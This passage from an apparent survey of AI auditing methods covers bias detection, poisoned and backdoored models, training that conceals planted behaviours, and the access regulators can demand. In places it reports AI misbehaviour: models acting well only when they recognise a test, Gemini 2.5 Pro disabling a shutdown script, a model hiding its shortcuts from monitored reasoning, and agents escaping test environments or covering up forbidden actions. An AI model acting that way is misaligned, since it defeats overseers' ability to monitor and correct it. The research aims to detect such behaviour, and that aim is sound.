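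In one audit about age, steering made a model mention lithium in a case involving a different drug. The auditor pursued a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium and never tested whether the patient's age mattered. The auditor's score fell from 3.11 to 1.00.

This auditor struggled to find the age bias, but paired prompts should reveal it easily. To enter the suite, a model had to choose aggressive treatment for at least 60% of the young patients and at most 30% of the otherwise matching patients who weren't young. In 50 pairs, a gap of 30 points means that at least 15 more answers change in one direction than in the other, which is significant on McNemar's test however the remaining answers fall. Without internal tools, the auditor used an average of only 3.4 of its 15 turns, so its low scores reflect its strategy more than the limits of black-box testing. Pairing works here because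 age is an obvious trait to vary, but it would not help an auditor who hadn't thought of the trait.

### An audit of poisoned models

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) used 108 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each trained on 1,000 normal examples and 10 to 50 poisoned ones. The hidden behaviour, learned from the poisoned examples, was to insert particular content when doing one type of task. For example, a model might keep mentioning Guatemala in short poems. The researchers call this "biased content", but it isn't social bias.

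Their black-box audit compares the trained model with the original. It first looks for tasks on which the two models predict different next words, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D_JS = ½ D(p ‖ m) + ½ D(q ‖ m)

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities, m is their average, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Identical predictions give zero. If one model gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives each 0.5, the result is about 0.10. The audit averages the result over many positions for each of 141 tasks and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages. It then checks whether the trained model's replies to those tasks keep repeating something that never appears in the original's replies.

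The black-box ranking put the poisoned task in the top three for 73 of the 108 models. When Sun and colleagues ranked tasks by changes in the models' final hidden states, the poisoned task was in the top three for 25 models, and when they used attention outputs, for 29. When every method used the same smaller set of prompts, the black-box ranking still put the poisoned task in the top three for 66 models. The full black-box audit identified the poisoned task in 56 models, including 45 of the 53 in which the inserted content appeared in at least 60% of replies. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

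Internal signals did much better with clean models for comparison, placing the poisoned task in the top three every time. However, this could have added at most eight correct reports to the full audit, and few auditors would have a clean model trained on the same task. The comparison also seems to detect training on a task, whether or not anyone poisoned it. In three matched pairs, the attention signal ranked the task first in both the clean and the poisoned model.

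The internal states therefore added little to this audit, but the researchers tested fairly crude summaries of them. Each signal averaged activations from the last layer over a whole task, which could easily hide a change that affects only a few words.

### False alarms

An audit that reports every possible flaw in every model will catch all the planted ones, but it will also raise false alarms. Liu and Yang measured this problem in a blinded test on models that predict the outcomes of stroke patients from 25 clinical variables. These are not language models, but the correct answer for each was known. The researchers planted one flaw, such as underestimating the risk for a subgroup, in each of 24 copies and mixed these with eight clean models. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could run calculations and query the models but had no access to their weights.

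Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also reported many other problems, and 60% of the 1,089 reports that a program could check failed the test the researchers had set in advance. Most of the failures described something that was in the model but too small to count. About 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't there. A script written to find the planted flaws found all 24, but the people who wrote it knew what kinds of flaw to look for.

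Tests of auditors on language models often include few harmless models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent caught three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless models. But an auditor who wrongly accused half of all harmless models would still clear both one time in four. The saboteurs also had not been trained to conceal their sabotage.

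### Traces left by narrow training

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than a natural one because of the way researchers plant it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that had been given narrow extra training, for example on false facts about baking. They ran 10,000 random texts through each model and its original version, then averaged the differences between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens. Although the texts had nothing to do with baking, adding one of these averages to the activations of the model trained on baking facts made it write about cakes.

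An AI agent that saw these results and could send five prompts identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent that did not see the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes these traces. If every training example is about baking, a constant push towards baking improves the model's predictions on all of them. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along the direction of this push with the original model's values. Three models then predicted their training documents less well, and two of them predicted ordinary text better. Training for general conversation, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. A stereotype learned from billions of varied documents probably leaves no such simple trace either.

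Szablewski and colleagues show how much the training method affects whether an auditor finds a behaviour, even when the behaviour is equally strong. They gave small models harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in military conversations, and matched how often different versions showed each habit. Using activation oracles, an auditor identified the right habit 41.1% of the time when researchers had trained it in directly, and 16.3% of the time when the model had learned it only by imitating another trained model's answers. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers built the habit into a stage of the original developer's training in which the model learns to prefer one of two answers.

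Mixing unrelated text into the training data may not reliably make the test more realistic. Minder and colleagues found that it removed most of the trace. In eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues, however, it clearly lowered the oracles' accuracy in two, raised it in two, and made little difference in four. An auditing tool's score on models with planted behaviours may therefore depend as much on the training method as on the tool.

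Planting a behaviour can also damage the model. Wang and colleagues found that some of the planted models other researchers had released had become noticeably worse at ordinary conversation. They recommend moving the trained weights part of the way back towards the original ones:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_trained

For one age-biased model, q = 0.8 restored some of the model's lost abilities and left the bias about as strong as before. Less damage doesn't always make a bias harder to find. Race-biased models that kept more medical accuracy showed more relevant words on the Jacobian lens, while gender-biased models that kept more conversational ability showed fewer.

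### Concealment and the missing clean model

Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones, because models can be trained to conceal them. In AuditBench, average success across tools was 51.3% for document-trained models with the milder concealment and 22.2% for conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment. Learning to predict text doesn't reward such concealment, but later training may have a similar effect. An auditor who directly asked the models in Hofmann and colleagues' dialect study about Black people would have got favourable descriptions that hid the models' dialect bias, much as the trained denials in AuditBench hide planted behaviours.

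The lack of a clean comparison model is a more serious obstacle to applying these results. Using activation differences to identify the baking models required each model's original version, as did the poisoning audit. Szablewski and colleagues also got their best results by comparing models, and they point out that many frontier models have no natural reference. If a company's later training introduces a bias, an auditor with access to the earlier version can compare the two. But if the model learned the bias during its first training on human text, the only earlier version is a network of random numbers. Comparing the model with that network would show everything the model has learned, including grammar, without isolating the bias.

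Some evidence suggests that auditors tested on planted behaviours can also find natural ones. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. The agent uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. It also found behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, including a tendency to drift into what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state. A small difference in the advice given to men and women would be much harder to notice in a transcript than that state. We also can't infer from the seven-in-ten result what share of Claude 4's natural behaviours the agent missed, because nobody has a complete list of them.

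## Choosing the access and evidence an audit needs

An audit's evidence, and therefore its quality, depends on what the company lets the auditor see. Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor should ask for, but deciding exactly what she wants to claim settles part of the disagreement.

### Arguments for and against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that questioning a model is not enough to audit it rigorously. Auditors can't test every input a language model accepts, so they test the ones they consider relevant and can miss failures nobody thought of. A company that knows the test questions can train its model to pass them. A chatbot also combines a model with filters, so an auditor who can only question the whole product can't tell whether the model gave an acceptable answer or a filter blocked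 a bad one.

With the weights, an auditor could calculate which small changes to a prompt would do most to produce a harmful reply, instead of guessing. She could also train the model a little further to see whether a behaviour the company says it removed comes back. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

One of their examples is an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. If she only asks the model questions, the most she can report is that she found no pandering. She would have stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal. That would rarely happen, though, because a model that can discuss politics has to keep track of what the user has said. A classifier would probably find the user's politics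 in any capable model, whether or not it pandered.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides concrete evidence about the system being audited, works for any type of model and carries less risk of leaks. The results reflect how the system would behave in practice only if the auditor tests the same product that people use, so Cen and Alur go too far in considering this guaranteed. Banaji's group found that one hidden line of instructions made a chatbot's website and its interface for programmers give different results.

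The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Casper and colleagues also count ordinary testing among an auditor's tools, and Cen and Alur do not settle when an audit needs more than that. Later evidence for white-box access is mixed. In AuditBench, for example, the three most successful tools did not use activations. The case for outside-the-box access looks stronger. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian, descriptions of its activations suggested a cause, but the researchers needed the training data to find the faulty examples.

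Companies worry that auditors could leak their models' weights. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that runs an auditor's analyses on the company's own servers without letting her copy the model. She could develop the analyses on a mock model first. Such an interface is hard to make secure, because some combinations of harmless-looking numbers would let someone reconstruct the weights. For unrestricted access, the auditor could follow confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors and work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites.

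### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped pursuing near-complete reverse-engineering of networks. It now chooses a concrete task, tries the simplest methods first and judges them by whether they work. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations. It concluded that it had learned far more from practical tests, such as the one on harmful requests.

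One of the team's examples comes from Anthropic, whose standard tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. After researchers subtracted a direction for "being tested" from its activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. This method, called steering, worked at least as well as sparse autoencoders, even though researchers had put much more effort into autoencoders.

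Another investigation needed no internal tools. While solving maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. Its written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

The team accepts that a practical task can also mislead. A lie detector that responds only to explicit statements like "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a badly chosen test but still miss real deception. An auditing tool tuned on models that mention race in their reasoning could fail in the same way on models that don't.

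### A defence of full understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, gives a personal defence of the more ambitious aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing one value at a time. Each value gives a small clue, and the programmer may hold on to a wrong assumption for hours. A proper debugger shows the program's state and exposes several wrong assumptions at once. The comparison suits bias audits because two hiring models can give the same answers for different reasons.

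Gao also argues that a method that works for unknown reasons may fail without warning on future models, whereas an understanding of why it works is more likely to carry over. Researchers have made measurable progress towards such understanding. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is somewhat generous, because the group trained new models to be easy to interpret instead of interpreting existing ones. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures Gao and colleagues can devise.

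A reader replied in the comments that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require proving that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. For example, an auditor might show that one circuit treats men and women alike, but gender could still affect the decision through another part of the model.

For most audits, Google DeepMind's approach is the better choice today, because an auditor can find and confirm a particular bias without understanding the whole model. Full understanding matters most for certifying that a model has no bias of a certain kind, which nobody can yet do for a large language model. Google DeepMind's team argues that the field has put too much effort into pursuing full understanding compared with practical work, but it doesn't want that research to stop.

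### Anthropic's shift and the decline of written reasoning

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to break networks into understandable parts and explain how these interact. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months.

However, Lindsey argues that the need for tools to monitor activations is becoming more urgent, because models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also has to investigate incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators often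 need to know what the model was representing when it acted.

This is consistent with Google DeepMind's advice to try simple methods first. Reading the written reasoning solved the shutdown puzzle because the source of Gemini's confusion appeared there. If models' written reasoning becomes less complete, reading it will fail more often and auditors will need internal tools sooner. It already fails to reveal bias in some cases, including the Claude 4 Sonnet hiring decisions that Karvonen and Marks examined.

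### Whether bias is in the model at all

These positions all treat bias as something inside a model that a good enough method could find. Another view is that bias is a relation between a system and its use, so inspecting the weights cannot show whether the system is biased.

The dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, is a good argument for this view. As Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, recount, the news organisation ProPublica found that the software wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score implied the same risk for both groups. Invented figures for two groups of 100 defendants show how both could be right:

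| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked high-risk | 50, of whom 30 reoffend | 20, of whom 12 reoffend |
| Marked low-risk | 50, of whom 10 reoffend | 80, of whom 16 reoffend |
| Share of non-reoffenders marked high-risk | 20 of 60 (33%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |

In both groups, 60% of those marked high-risk and 20% of those marked low-risk go on to reoffend, so the labels are calibrated. But people in group A who won't reoffend are three times as likely to be marked high-risk as their counterparts in the other group. When groups reoffend at different rates, a tool that makes mistakes generally can't be calibrated and also have equal false positive rates. An auditor who understood every weight would still have to decide which of these two standards matters.

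The way an employer or a court uses a model can also change its behaviour. Karvonen and Marks widened Mistral Small's racial gap by adding details about an employer to the prompt, without changing the weights. An audit of the weights alone would have applied with or without those details, but it would not have shown which prompt an applicant would face.

The relational view is right about the final verdict, but internal evidence is still useful. To judge whether a decision was fair, people need to know whether the software used the applicant's gender and whether it would have treated an equally qualified man differently. Both are questions of fact, and experiments on activations can help answer the first. An auditor's report should therefore separate what she measured from the standard she used to call it bias.

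### What written reasoning can hide

Reading a model's reasoning is easier than interpreting its activations and requires no access to them. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes how training can make that reasoning misleading. During one training run, developers had a penalty for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied it to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

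An auditor who counted only the shortcuts the model admitted would have reported a large improvement. This was one training run on shortcuts, so it doesn't prove that the same would happen with prejudice. But the mechanism is general. If training penalises a model for writing about an applicant's race, the model can avoid the penalty by leaving race out of its written reasoning and still use it in the decision.

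Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. An auditor who plans to rely on written reasoning should therefore ask whether the company has ever penalised it during training, because she can't tell from the reasoning itself. Activations may have the same problem. If developers penalised a model based on a probe's readings during training, the model might learn to represent the concept in a form that the probe can't detect.

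### How long a behavioural result lasts

Testing behaviour avoids the problem of misleading reasoning, but the results can go out of date. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested this by repeating an audit over 13 months. Models from five companies decided whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. The founders differed only in gender, origin and university, which was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or not (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). The 46 runs each put 216 founder profiles to a model 25 times, making 248,400 calls in total.

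The first round, in September 2025, covered four models. A year later, their providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the service that Facchini had used. The fourth, GPT-4.1, was still available under the same identifier. Given byte-for-byte identical prompts, it still gave more money to founders from elite universities, but this premium was about four fifths of its original size, and the model's overall pattern of bias had changed significantly.

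Facchini suspects that OpenAI changed how it served the model, for example through new filters or default settings, but can't prove it. The first round didn't record which version the provider served, and for GPT-4.1 the only evidence of the version served is the code that made the requests. Facchini also developed the hypotheses about change over time after seeing both years' data. Both points make the cause of the difference less certain, though neither accounts for the difference itself.

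The direction of the bias was more stable than its size. All 16 runs on the original pitch showed an elite premium, as did 33 of the 36 model and pitch combinations in six newer tests. Facchini proposes that models that learned from similar text share such a bias as a class, while an audit's figures describe one model on one date. That fits the university premium, but other biases have changed direction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares how models screened tens of thousands of paired job applications. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, whereas every model from 2024 or later with complete data either favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 points or showed no significant gap.

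New versions can also change decisions much more sharply. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compares how earlier and later versions of two models reviewed scientific papers. The share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points between versions of Claude Opus and by 53 between versions of Gemini. Running the same version again changed the verdict on at most five papers.

Some laws treat an audit as valid for longer than the model may stay the same. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and each audit is valid for up to a year. Facchini found that providers gave between zero and six months' notice before they changed or retired a model. In October 2026, for example, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the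 model changes and labelling every reply with the model version that produced it.

An organisation that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can avoid much of this problem by keeping the same weights. But internal evidence also goes out of date when the weights change. Prama and colleagues found that further training altered the connections they had mapped.

### Convincing reports with irrelevant evidence

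People and AI auditors can cite internal evidence without checking that it supports their conclusions. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested this with 60 passages from laws and policies about AI. Qwen 2.5 7B wrote reports on what each passage required. Depending on the condition, it also received notes on the passage, internal evidence from Gemma 2 2B's processing of it, or both. The internal evidence included sparse autoencoder labels and words from the logit lens. In a control condition, Yoo gave Qwen internal evidence from a different passage without telling it about the switch.

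Qwen wrote 600 reports under ten conditions, and human reviewers scored 240 of them from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better in every column of the table except misuse, which measures reliance on irrelevant or overinterpreted internal evidence.

| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correct | Supported by the passage | Useful | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
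| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

Internal evidence alone made the reports less useful and tied them less closely to the passage. Supplying both internal evidence and the notes produced the most useful reports. This combination also had the most items, about 23 on average, compared with 20 for internal evidence alone and 3 for the notes alone, so its size may have helped.

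The control condition, which supplied evidence from the wrong passage, gave the most worrying result. Of its 60 reports, 39 were largely correct but badly misused that evidence, and only three of those 39 included a warning that it was weak. Qwen cited 9.65 items per report, almost as many as the 10.13 it cited when the internal evidence was relevant, so a long list of citations did not indicate quality.

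Qwen 2.5 7B could write a correct report just by reading the passage, so this is a poor test of whether internal evidence can help. In an audit for hidden bias, the activations might contain information that the text doesn't. Qwen is also small, and a stronger auditor might detect the mismatch. But a regulator could easily use the same control before trusting an auditor's report on a hiring model, by giving the auditor activations from another model and checking whether its conclusions change. If they don't, the internal evidence didn't contribute to them.

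### What regulators can demand now

Investigators with different access can reach different findings about the same incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine an AI financial adviser that begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm that runs it has the logs, the instructions and the documents the adviser consulted, so it might find that someone had tampered with a document. The model's developer can check whether poisoned training examples were responsible. An outside regulator who sees only the conversations can show that the adviser misled clients, but can say little with confidence about why.

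Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to request access to a model through a programming interface or other suitable technical means, including source code, and to appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

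The article doesn't mention weights or activations. "Other suitable technical means" seems broad enough to cover an interface that lets auditors read and change activations, but a company might dispute that. The Commission can use the power when a company's documents are not enough to assess whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models. A single employer's biased hiring software wouldn't normally qualify. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the first formal investigations are likely to concern AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that escaped from test environments, rather than bias.

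In the United States, the main new commitments are voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline implements the White House accord of September 2026, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. A promise to hire auditors doesn't by itself give them access to activations or training data, and a regulator can't fine a company for breaking a voluntary commitment.

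Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Their tasks would include verifying safety practices and reporting incidents. This access could also support an audit of bias or manipulation, if the evaluators chose to carry one out and could publish their findings.

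### Matching claims to evidence

An auditor can save much effort by turning her question into a precise test before she asks for access. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes training an AI system to do this by writing short programs. One question it should handle is whether a model treats users differently once it infers something about their identity. A program could generate 20 requests for advice, send each one with and without a detail that suggests the user is a woman, and compare a judge's scores for the replies. Anyone with the same access could rerun it. The program would answer the question only as its author defined it, so people would still need to check that the definition captures what they care about.

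Some claims need much more access and evidence than others. A black-box test can show that a mortgage model treats matched applicants differently, but only an experiment on its activations can show that a particular internal direction contributes to the difference. Changing the activations as strongly as the mortgage study did doesn't show that the direction matters in ordinary use. The table below lists the least evidence that would support each claim, provided the auditor has recorded the date, the model version and the full prompts.

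| Claim | Least access | Least evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system treated matched people differently in these tests | questions to the product that people actually use | paired prompts, with a test for chance |
| The difference is an unjustified bias | the same | the paired results, plus a stated standard of fairness for this use |
| The system still behaves this way | the same, at a later date | a repeat of the test after any change to the model, instructions or filters |
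| The system will behave this way in new situations | the same | predictions written down in advance and checked on new kinds of case |
| The model represents a person's race or gender | activations | a probe that works on new topics and does better than the text alone and untrained copies |
| That representation affects decisions | the ability to change activations | changes no larger than real text produces, compared with random changes of equal size |
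| The model planned to manipulate a user | activations from the conversation, and the ability to change them | signs of the plan before the manipulative message, and a different message when researchers alter them |
| A particular stage of training caused the bias | model versions from before and after that stage | the same test on both versions, with the same instructions and filters |
| Particular training examples caused the bias | training data and the ability to retrain | otherwise identical models trained with and without those examples |
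| The developer has removed the bias, not just suppressed it | weights and the ability to retrain | new behavioural tests, new probes, and no faster relearning than in a model that never had the bias |
| The bias is rare for inputs of a stated kind | questions to the product | a large random sample of such inputs, with an upper limit on the rate |
| The model has no bias of this kind on any input | full access | no existing method is sufficient for a large language model |
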